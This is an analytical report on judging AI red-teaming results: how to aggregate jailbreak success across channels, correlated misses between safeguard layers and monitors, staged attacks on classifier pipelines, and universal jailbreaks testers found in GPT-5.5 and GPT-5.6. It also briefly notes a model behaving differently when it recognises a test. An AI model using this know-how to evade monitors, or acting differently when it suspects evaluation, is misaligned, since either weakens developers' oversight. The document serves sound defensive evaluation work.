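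### Five rules and the questions they answer

| Rule | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | What share of attempts succeeds if attackers spread them evenly? | 0.87% |
| Highest success rate | How likely is success for someone who gets one attempt and knows the weakest channel? | 2% |
| Share of goals reachable by any channel | How many of the prohibited goals can an attacker reach somewhere? | Requires results for each goal |
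| Chance of at least one success within a budget | How likely is an attacker with fixed resources to succeed? | 91% in 40 hours |
| Lowest cost to success | How much does the easiest route cost? | 17 hours on average |

An average is useful for estimating total harm if the tester weights it by how often attackers use each channel. Suppose attackers make 90,000 attempts a month by single prompt, 9,000 by long conversation and 1,000 by fine-tuning, with success rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. The expected number of successes is 90 + 45 + 20 = 155. If a tenth of the single-prompt attempts moved to fine-tuning, the total would rise to 326, although no channel had become weaker. The tester therefore has to recalculate the weighted average whenever attackers switch channels.

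An attacker's chance of success within a fixed budget depends on how they divide it among the channels. An attacker who knows that fine-tuning is the weakest channel and spends all 100 attempts on it succeeds 87% of the time, while one who doesn't know which is weakest and splits the attempts evenly among the three channels succeeds 58% of the time. A tester who makes 100 attempts on every channel will succeed at least once 93% of the time, but that figure is for a budget of 300 attempts.

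To calculate the share of goals reachable through at least one channel, a tester needs a record of which goals succeeded on each channel. If the three channels reach 10, 39 and 87 of 100 goals, together they reach at least 87 and possibly all 100. The total would be about 93 if successes on the three channels were independent.

Some attackers may succeed much sooner than average. If every attempt has the same chance of succeeding, an average of 17 hours for single prompts means that half of the people using them would succeed within 12 hours, and a tenth within two. For a severe harm, the time by which a tenth have succeeded may matter more than the average.

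Developers sometimes score different channels by different rules in the same document. For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often the model withstands the worst case, while for automated prompt injections it reports the average success rate per attempt. Each rule can suit its own test, but a reader cannot tell from the two scores which channel is weaker.

### When attempts are not independent

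The formula for repeated attempts assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts often break both assumptions. The table compares the independent case with two others that have the same average success rate per attempt. In one, the attacker uses ten groups of ten near-identical prompts, and the prompts in each group either all succeed or all fail. In the other, attempts succeed at ten times the average rate on a tenth of the goals and never succeed on the rest.

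| Success per attempt | 100 independent attempts | Ten groups of ten | Only a tenth of goals are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 87% | 18% | 10% |

An attacker who learns from failures creates the opposite kind of dependence. If the success rate starts at 0.5% and doubles after every 25 attempts, the chance of success within 100 attempts is 85%, compared with 39% if the rate stays at 0.5%. A tester who extrapolates from the first few attempts would therefore underestimate this attacker's chance of success and overestimate that of someone who repeats the same prompt.

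Some goals are much harder to reach than others. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) repeatedly sent 100 harmful requests to several models without a jailbreak. Llama 3 gave a harmful answer to 16 of them within 5 tries and to 27 within 80. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, 16 within 5 tries would imply 94 within 80.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences when they predict the results of larger tests. They assume that success rates across goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If S is the share of goals reached in n attempts, the predicted share for a larger number N is:

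share reached in N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from the number of successes on each goal. A small α means that many goals are very hard, so extra attempts help less. If an attacker reaches half of the goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that they will reach 80% in 1,000 attempts. If every attempt on every goal had the same chance of success, the prediction would be 99.9%.

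Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the results for 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that an attack with a higher success rate on a single attempt can have a lower one over many. On GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

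The beta distribution does not fit every attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), attacks succeeded on almost every try for some goals and never in 100 tries for many others, and a single beta curve could not describe both groups. When 100 tries all fail, success might be impossible or just rare. Even if the tries are independent, 100 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.6%, so a prediction for 1,000 attempts depends heavily on how the tester treats goals with no successes.

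Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, 100 failed attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of goals when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but on 50% when a language model evaluated the answers. An informal manual review put the figure at 42%. Like Ulurmak and Kurban, the paper recommends reporting results at several budgets.

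### Layers that miss the same attacks

Multiplying failure rates is also risky for the safeguard layers within a channel. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. When ρ is zero, only the product p₁p₂ remains. A positive ρ adds to it.

OpenAI's results for the monitor that checks GPT-5.6's conversations show how large the difference can be. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures:

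| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on generated answers | Overall recall | Overall recall if misses were independent | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% | 0.82 |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 0.39 |

For cybersecurity, the prompt check misses 25.1% and the answer check misses 20.2%. If these misses were independent, both checks would miss 5.1%, but they actually miss 19.4%, almost four times as much. Adding the prompt check to the answer check therefore raises recall by only 0.8 percentage points. For biology, the misses overlap much less, and adding the prompt check halves the share missed by the answer check.

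These calculations assume that all three recall figures cover the same cases and that a detection at either stage counts as a catch. OpenAI does not say whether either assumption holds. If some cases contained a harmful prompt but no harmful answer, they would not apply. The evaluation set also includes many borderline cases, and a case with an ambiguous prompt may well have an ambiguous answer too.

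Even if the assumptions hold, a high correlation here would be unsurprising, because the same monitoring system checks both prompts and answers. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less similar. This is sensible, but we can't tell from the recall figures whether it works, because they cover only the monitor.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different types of layer miss the same dangerous actions. The layers checked 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which were dangerous. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%. The pattern layer missed 13.4% alone and 1.3%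 in combination with one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all layers) ÷ ln(geometric mean of their separate miss rates)

For two layers, the geometric mean is √(p₁p₂). By this measure, any two judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the pattern layer plus a judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1. With OpenAI's figures, the formula gives 1.1 layers for the two cybersecurity checks and 1.35 for biology.

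A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of what it added to the others. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that combinations of three judges had missed. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same one, once Yang excluded a judge with incomplete records. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that models from different providers make correlated errors, and leaves open whether the layers around agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

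Yang's result does not show that fixed patterns are a reliable second layer against attackers, because nobody in the experiment adapted to the patterns. An attacker who knew them could word an action to avoid them all. The patterns also missed 52.9% of a set of actions from domains they did not cover. Yang found no clear link between the pattern layer's failures and the judges' failures, but this does not establish that the two fail independently.

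The results also depended on whether referrals to a human counted as catches. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if they did and 9.8% if they did not. A tester should count referrals as catches only if someone will review them before the action takes place.

### Three quantities for a layered system

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that testers often confuse three measurements:

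| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Goals vulnerable under separate attacks | Attack each layer with prompts designed to beat it, then compare the goals reached | Whether an attacker can reach the same goals past each layer |
| Inputs on which layers fail together | Send the same prompts through every layer | Whether the layers miss the same attacks, which determines ρ |
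| Success against the assembled stack | Attack all the layers at once | What an attacker of the real system would achieve |

Results from attacking each layer separately cannot replace a test of the assembled stack. An attacker might achieve every goal against each of two layers when tested alone, but need different prompts for each, with no single prompt that gets past both. The separate success rates would then be 100%, even though no attack would get through the assembled stack.

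Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. The layers were a filter for improbable text, a check for unusual tokens, two activation probes, a system prompt encouraging refusal, a method that alters copies of the prompt and compares the model's answers to them, and a guard model that classifies prompts and answers. An automated search tried to reach 100 harmful goals in each of three runs. Without safeguards, the search succeeded 74% of the time. Five layers made no clear difference, the altered-copies method lowered the rate to 65%, and the guard model lowered it to 3%.

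When the layers were attacked separately, the successful goals overlapped heavily. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between pairs of layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, so most of the overlap came from some goals being easier than others. Without the unprotected runs, a tester could easily have attributed the overlap to weaknesses shared by the layers.

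When every layer received the same 800 attack prompts, the guard model blocked 786. The text filter and one probe blocked none, so their failures matched perfectly.

To compare the assembled stack with its parts, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the goals that succeeded against every layer separately, then attacked the layers together:

| Layers | Estimate from separate attacks | Measured together | Strongest layer alone |
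|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Text filter and token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two activation probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |

The results for all seven layers are too close to distinguish. In the other rows, the estimate from separate attacks made the stack look safer than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between layers, but chance differences between runs can explain at least one of the gaps, the one for the text filter and token check. These two layers let almost every attack prompt through. In separate runs, attackers succeeded on 72% and 74% of goals, and the correlation between the two sets of outcomes was 0.60, so the two-layer identity gives an estimate of 65% for the pair. The estimate is too low because a goal missed by chance in either run counts as protected, although the layers did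 nothing to protect it.

The estimate for false refusals was also too optimistic. When the layers were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled stack refused 83. Some layers changed the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that no layer caused alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts designed to look suspicious.

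The guard model admitted 3% of attacks from the original search but 19% from an attacker model that rewrote its own prompts, even though the rewriting attack tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. On every other layer, this smaller budget made the rewriting attack less successful than the original search. Across 300 paired attempts on the guard, both attacks succeeded in 3, only the original search in 6, and only the rewriting attack in 55. Averaging the two results gives a failure rate of 11% for the guard, but an attacker who could try both methods would have succeeded in 64 cases, or 21%.

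In a repeat on Llama 2, none of 300 attempts succeeded against the seven-layer stack, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Without the guard model, attackers succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% in the estimate from separate attacks.

Both models are small and old, and the attacks used only single prompts, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The method also becomes less informative as safeguards improve, because a tester cannot measure whether two layers fail together if one of them almost never fails.

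### Attacks on complete pipelines

An attacker who studies the whole system can succeed much more often than standard attacks do. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline with classifiers on the inputs and outputs of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. On a set of clearly harmful requests, the strongest standard attack they tried achieved 0% of goals. An attack that targeted the layers in stages achieved 71%, with up to 40 attempts per goal.

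The staged attack took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor and relied on knowing which layer had blocked a request. A version developed on a different pipeline did not need that knowledge, and it reached 33% of goals after 15 processor hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the first search would cost about $1,500 and the second about $45, and the attacker could reuse the results on many goals.

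McKenzie and colleagues gave the defence an advantage by letting it refuse 15% of harmless requests, which would be too many for most products. However, the output classifier checked only finished answers, and they expect the 33% attack would fail against one that checks answers as the model writes them. They also recommend making all refusals look alike, so that an attacker cannot tell which layer caused them.

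Developers face a similar problem when they fix a known attack. Before GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor hours to search for universal jailbreaks. The best one barely reduced the model's ability on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the jailbroken model scored 83.0% with blocking turned off, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, this jailbreak initially succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after further fixes, but the 0% applies only to this jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours, although it had information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

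Combining layers can still help a great deal against attackers who do not adapt. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, then recommended three combinations for different needs. The first two columns of results come from Vicuna and GPT-3.5 for attacks and from three other models for answer quality. The last two come from GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| Priority | Average cut in attack success | Loss of answer quality | Cut on newer models | Harmless prompts refused on newer models |
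|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | 9.2% | 96.3–100% | 7.6–8.0% |
| Answer quality | 94.6% | 7.8% | 92.3–96.1% | 7.2–8.0% |
| Low memory use | 86.7% | 9.6% | 84.8–90.4% | 1.2% |

The harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

Luo and Han also published results for many of the defences separately, which makes it possible to compare the measured cuts with those that independent failures would produce:

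| Combination | Separate cuts | Expected if failures were independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 54.0%, 79.9% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Two output guards | 67.0%, 70.8% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Four output guards | 67.0%, 70.8%, 15.8%, 67.2% | 97.3% | 87.6% |
| An input pair and an output pair | 82.3%, 83.7% | 97.1% | 94.6% |

The multiplication is only approximate because each cut is an average over five attacks and two models. Still, every combination did worse than it would have if its guards missed attacks independently of one another. Going from two output guards to four raised the cut by less than four percentage points. Two input guards combined with two output guards did considerably better than four output guards, perhaps because guards at different stages catch different attacks.

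Averaging over attacks can also hide one that still works. An average cut of 86.7% across five attacks could mean that the defence stopped four completely while the fifth still succeeded two-thirds as often as before. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models and tested only single prompts, so the cuts probably overstate the protection against someone who targets the combined defences. They also combined only the best defences from each stage, so they may have missed a better combination of individually weaker ones.

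### Choosing the headline figure

The best figure depends on the decision the test has to inform:

| Decision | Headline figure |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a model when one success could be catastrophic | Chance of at least one success within the attacker's budget, with free choice of channel |
| Whether a new version is harder to misuse | Share of goals reachable by any channel, with equal budgets for both versions |
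| Which channel to strengthen next | Cost to success on each channel |
| How much harm to expect from frequent, less serious attacks | Average success rate, weighted by attackers' use of each channel |
| How exposed users are to an attacker who gets one try | Highest success rate on any channel or attack |
| Whether to keep a layer | Success against the assembled system with and without that layer |

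For a release decision, testers should measure an attacker's chance of success by attacking the assembled system. Multiplying the results for separate layers is useful for planning, but the experiments above show that it can make a system look much safer than it is. The spending rule should start from the cost to success on each channel, because an average would hide the cheapest route.

Every headline figure needs a measure of uncertainty. Testers can estimate it by recalculating the figure many times on random samples of the goals, keeping all attempts on a goal together because they are not independent. The highest rate among several channels may be partly due to chance. If five channels all have a true success rate of 10% and the tester tries 50 goals on each, the highest measured rate will be about 15% on average. Retesting the channel with the highest rate and using only the new attempts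 removes this bias.

A report should list untested channels next to the headline figure rather than average them in as zeros. Leaving out a channel can only make the attacker's best option look weaker than it is. The measured chance of success is therefore a lower bound for the whole system, and the measured lowest cost is an upper bound on the attacker's true lowest cost.

The share of harmless requests refused belongs there too, measured on the same assembled system and settings. It helps to report separate rates for ordinary traffic and for harmless requests that resemble attacks, because the two can differ widely. A developer deciding whether to keep a layer can then compare the attacks it stops with the harmless requests it blocks.

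For example, a tester might report that professional programmers with ordinary accounts and 40 hours per goal reached 12 of 50 goals through chat or fine-tuning. That is 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14–37%. The tester would add that the fastest success took 9 hours, that nobody tested stolen vetted accounts, and that the system refused 0.5% of ordinary requests and 6% of legitimate security questions.

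## Judging a red-teaming report

Most people who rely on a developer's red-teaming results see only a few paragraphs in the developer's system card, and sometimes a separate report from an outside tester. Leaving out the details of an attack is sensible, because they could help someone repeat it. But a developer can explain how it ran a test without describing the attacks, and readers need that explanation to interpret the result.

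### A checklist for readers

| Item | What the report should state | What can go wrong if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Channels covered | Every route the testers attacked | Readers take a chat result for a result about the whole product |
| Layers switched on | Which safeguards were active, and how they differed from the released version | Readers credit or blame safeguards that nobody tested |
| Tester access | What testers could see or do that an ordinary user can't | Readers misjudge how long an outsider would need |
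| Effort per channel | People, hours and computing spent on each route | "None found" may only reflect a short search |
| Freedom to change channel | Whether testers could switch routes when one failed | Readers assume the test could detect displacement |
| Retesting after fixes | Who retested, on which version, with old or new attacks | A fix for one attack looks like a general improvement |
| Capability kept | How well the model works under the attack | A jailbreak that cripples the model counts as much as one that doesn't |
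| What nobody tested | A list of the remaining routes | Readers assume those routes are safe |

The second item is easy to get wrong because some of the most alarming results come from tests with the safeguards off. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the result indicates what an attacker could gain from a jailbreak that left the models' abilities intact, not how hard the safeguards are to get past.

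Even when a report covers every question on the list, the choice of requests can change the result. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. On OpenAI's own severe biology prompts, the model scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses without the monitors. Adding monitors should only make a system refuse more, so most of the gap must come from differences in the requests and the grading. SecureBio has also pointed out that the answers a model does give can vary a lot in risk.

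Readers should also check which jailbreaks the developer decided to count. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the resources an attacker needs would grow exponentially. The growth is exponential only if a single failure ruins the operation. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges and each jailbreak works 90% of the time. An attacker who has to start again after any failure would get through all 50 only 0.5% of the time, but one who can retry the failed step would need about 56 tries in total. The argument therefore depends on account bans or some other serious consequence of failure, and a report that relies on it should include evidence that those bans happen quickly.

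A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the report includes the number of hours spent searching. If a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up at any time, finding none in 300 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average rate as high as one every 100 hours. Finding none in 30 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one every 10 hours.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

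OpenAI released these models between April and September 2026, and outside testers looked for universal jailbreaks in all three.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to develop and worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from other outside testers' separate campaigns. The updates may also have stopped AISI's jailbreak, but no outside tester confirmed this.

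In the biology tests of GPT-5.5, experts who kept trying could get the model itself to fail, but the safety classifier caught the high-priority cases. A reader who saw only the model's failures would have thought the system weaker than it was.

OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.6 stopped its own best automated jailbreak, but AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. According to OpenAI, some of these allowed long agentic work to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, and appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. Four private red-teaming firms also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but does not say how many there were.

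OpenAI's automated search used more than 700,000 processor hours, while AISI's experts often needed only hours of their own time. A large automated search is therefore weak evidence that skilled people would find nothing.

On GPT-6 Astra, four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's internal searches did find new ones, which it then mitigated. The table applies five items from the checklist to the main outside test of each model:

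| Item | GPT-5.5 (AISI) | GPT-5.6 (AISI) | GPT-6 Astra (four private firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers switched on | Cyber safeguards, before several updates | Safeguards that OpenAI improved in response to findings | Safeguards with several blocking stages |
| Tester access | Not stated | The monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording and live classifier labels | Feedback on blocking at each stage |
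| Effort | Six hours for the jailbreak | Often hours per jailbreak | Not stated |
| Retesting after fixes | AISI could not verify the final version | AISI found jailbreaks in every round | Nothing qualified for a fix |
| Capability kept | Not stated | Apparently preserved | Part of the criteria |

All three tests concentrated on getting prohibited help through prompts, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI does not say whether testers could have switched to fine-tuning, stolen accounts or any other channel, and it does not list the channels they left out.

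### Did the safeguards improve between GPT-5.6 and Astra?

The drop in the outside tests from jailbreaks in every round to none probably reflects some real improvement. Astra also did far better than its predecessor on OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. But the outside tests changed in at least three ways.

The testers changed with Astra. In its account of the model's safeguard testing, OpenAI describes work by SecureBio and the four private firms but no round by AISI, the group that had broken the safeguards of both previous models.

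The private firms may also have had less information when testing Astra than when testing GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed them the safety monitor's private reasoning and live classifier labels for GPT-5.6. It describes feedback on blocking decisions at different stages for Astra, but does not mention the monitor's reasoning.

OpenAI's criteria also seem to have become stricter. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack produced prohibited output on several examples, and tried it on longer tasks only if it did. For Astra, OpenAI first checked how much prohibited behaviour the attack unlocked, then how much ability the model lost. Counting lost ability is reasonable, since a jailbreak that makes the model useless poses little threat. But a jailbreak that counted as a finding in July might not have qualified in September.

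The computing figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI reports 200,000 processor hours for one measured part of its automated attacks on Astra, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The Astra figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not the attacker models. OpenAI's attackers had also become more efficient, so the smaller number could represent a more thorough search.

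OpenAI could still have the same testers attack both models under equal conditions, provided it kept GPT-5.6's safeguards as they were at launch.

OpenAI improved its retesting by following the old jailbreaks with systematic variations and a search for new kinds of jailbreak. If the old jailbreaks fail but the variations still work, the developer may have blocked only particular wordings. If the variations fail too, the fix is broader. Only the search for new kinds can find what attackers might try next.

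### Later models

Newer versions of a model can be easier to jailbreak. OpenAI observed that jailbreak resistance had fallen in GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. It adjusted the model's refusal boundaries in response, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial fix. A buyer who applied the September results to the November model could have overestimated its resistance.

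GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, a test that looks artificial will overstate its resistance in normal use. Testers can reduce this by making their prompts resemble real traffic, and a report should state whether they did.

The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are a good example of independent retesting. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported four days later that the model had almost no trained refusals on one task. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio confirmed the fix and delivered its final report a week later, four days before the release. This is much better evidence than AISI could provide for GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but it covers only one task, and a week leaves little time to look for ways around the fix.

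Anthropic's September results for Claude Fable 5.1 do well on two checklist items because they include success rates with and without the added safeguards and the number of attempts attackers had. But they are for indirect prompt injection on a version that Anthropic has since replaced, so readers can't compare them with OpenAI's jailbreak rounds. Anthropic's figure for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash does worse because it is unclear which layers were on.

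### Do repeated fixes use up the attacks?

AISI's testing rounds on GPT-5.6 show that fixing known jailbreaks still left others in the system. They don't show whether fewer remained after each round. The time testers needed in each round would help to answer that.

Suppose a system has a certain number of jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and the developer completely fixes each one as soon as testers report it. The average time to the next discovery is then inversely proportional to the number left. If the first takes 2 hours on average, the later ones would take:

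| Jailbreaks at the start | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.3 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 | 2 hours | 2.02 hours | 2.04 hours | 2.06 hours | 2.08 hours |

Searches soon take much longer if there are only five jailbreaks. If there are a hundred, fixing five makes little difference, and the developer would do better to look for a change that stops many at once. OpenAI says only that AISI's jailbreaks often took hours, so readers cannot tell which row GPT-5.6 resembles. Publishing a few numbers for each round would give attackers nothing useful.

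In real searches, testers learn from earlier rounds, which shortens later searches, but they also usually find the easiest jailbreaks first, which makes later searches longer. Search times that rise steeply over several rounds would still be encouraging, while flat times would suggest that the fixes are too narrow.

### Did the next attack use another channel?

In its accounts of the three models, OpenAI does not say how each new jailbreak differed from the ones it had already fixed. AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find "similar jailbreaks", which suggests variations on the same approach more than a move to a different channel. OpenAI says only that the new jailbreaks on Astra came from searches for new methods.

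These rounds are therefore poor evidence about displacement. Running each new jailbreak on the old version would at least show whether the weakness was there before the fix.

Developers could publish a short entry for each serious finding, giving the channel, the general class of attack, the safeguard it defeated and whether the attack also worked before the last fix. The channel is worth including because some findings, such as the unmoderated product configurations AISI found, are gaps in coverage that better refusal training would not close.

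Comparing the threat model with the list of tests can reveal other gaps. For Astra, OpenAI lists stolen trusted identities and work divided among several accounts as threats, but its red-teaming results cover neither, so readers cannot tell how well the defences against them work.

### What privileged access does to the numbers

Outside testers often get information and tools that ordinary attackers lack. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the private reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off selected mitigations and enforcement so that AISI could test parts of the system separately.

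Letting testers read the monitor's reasoning and switch off individual safeguard layers makes good use of a short test. A tester who can read the reasoning knows why an attack failed and can correct it, while an outsider may see only a refusal. Switching off one layer can also reveal a weakness in another, as it did in SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The resulting times are hard to apply to real attackers, though. An expert who needs six hours with privileged access might need much longer without it, but nobody has published how much longer for these models. McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack on a test pipeline gives a rough idea. It achieved less than half as many goals when the attacker couldn't tell which layer had blocked a request, although part of that drop probably came from a change of pipeline.

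Real attackers have advantages too, mainly their numbers. Suppose a tester with privileged access needs six hours on average to find a jailbreak, and an outsider needs 60. If a hundred outsiders search independently and a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up at any time, the first of them will succeed after 36 minutes on average. That person may then share the method. Outsiders can also keep looking after launch, while testers usually have to stop.

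If account enforcement is disabled during testing, a method that needs thousands of suspicious queries may be easy for the tester but hard for a real attacker who keeps losing accounts. A report should therefore give the number of queries and flagged exchanges as well as the hours spent.

Testing with two groups works best. One gets privileged access and looks for as many weaknesses as possible. The other uses ordinary accounts that can be banned, and measures the resources a successful attack takes. Release decisions about severe harms should not rely entirely on the second group's results, because policies leak and some attackers steal credentials from insiders or vendors.

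### A 40-fold rise in expert effort

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the newer one, with the time rising from minutes to several hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

This is some of the best public evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but a comparison of two models can't establish a precise trend. Suppose each time came from a single search and a jailbreak was equally likely to turn up at any moment. Luck would then affect both times so much that an observed ratio of 40 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to more than 1,500. Experienced testers probably work more predictably than that, so the real uncertainty should be smaller. Repeating the search with several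 independent teams would reduce it further.

The two models also don't represent every developer or every kind of misuse. AISI's six-hour jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and its work on GPT-5.6 concerned cyber requests, where a developer has to allow much more legitimate activity that resembles an attack. Those later times therefore can't be used to judge whether the rise continued or reversed.

For someone deciding whether to release a model, the absolute time an attack takes matters more than the ratio. Several hours is still less than an expert's working day. If the same attacker could remove the model's refusals through fine-tuning in one hour, the time needed to get past the whole system's safeguards would have risen from minutes to only one hour.

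### What the standards ask for

Three documents from 2025 describe how developers should justify their safeguards. AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* is guidance. Developers can voluntarily follow the second, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The third, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, is a research paper by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

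| Document | What the developer should do | Conclusion about the whole system | Test with free choice of channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's principles | State what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan checks after release and justify the conclusion | Yes, on whether the safeguards meet the stated requirements | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess systemic risks, make safeguards robust under adversarial pressure and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, on whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable | Not required |
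| Clymer and colleagues | Estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then calculate how much misuse would remain | Yes, as an estimate of risk | Not required, but the method could use one |

All three ask for an overall judgement, but none requires the developer to measure an attacker's success when every channel is open. A developer could therefore follow any of them by testing chat, fine-tuning and account enforcement separately and connecting the results in a written argument. This can be adequate if the argument explains what an attacker would do after failing on one channel, but not if each test assumes a different attacker.

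AISI's principles begin with the safeguard requirements, which makes gaps in testing easier to spot. Suppose a developer says its safeguards must stop a novice with an ordinary account from getting help with a known pathogen. A reader can then check each piece of evidence against that attacker and notice if nobody tested whether the novice could use a fine-tuning service. The principles also include a plan to keep assessing the safeguards after release, which matters because new attack methods can make a good result out of date.

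The EU Code mentions both jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of adversarial pressure, so a developer that offers both chat and fine-tuning would struggle to justify testing only chat. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those with systemic risk. Developers can choose how to combine their results, and any of several aggregation rules could satisfy the Code, so two companies could both follow it and publish figures that aren't comparable.

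Clymer and colleagues' method comes closest to producing the kind of result a reader needs. A hypothetical developer first has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then feeds that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how many people the added effort would deter and how much harm the rest might cause. The developer can update the calculation during deployment as new jailbreaks appear.

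In this invented example, the estimate covers only one channel. Suppose 200 people a year would try to cause a certain harm, and unrestricted help from the model would raise each person's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would add an expected 1.8 successful attacks a year. Red-teamers find that a chat jailbreak takes 40 hours, and the developer estimates that only 10% of these people would persist that long. This lowers the expected addition to 0.18 attacks a year.

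If a fine-tuning attack takes 5 hours and 60% would persist, the correct figure is 1.08, six times as high. The developer should base the calculation on the effort required for the easiest channel each attacker can use, and update it when a fix changes which channel is easiest. Results from red-teaming each channel separately can provide a first estimate, but the developer should check it by letting testers choose their own route through the complete system.
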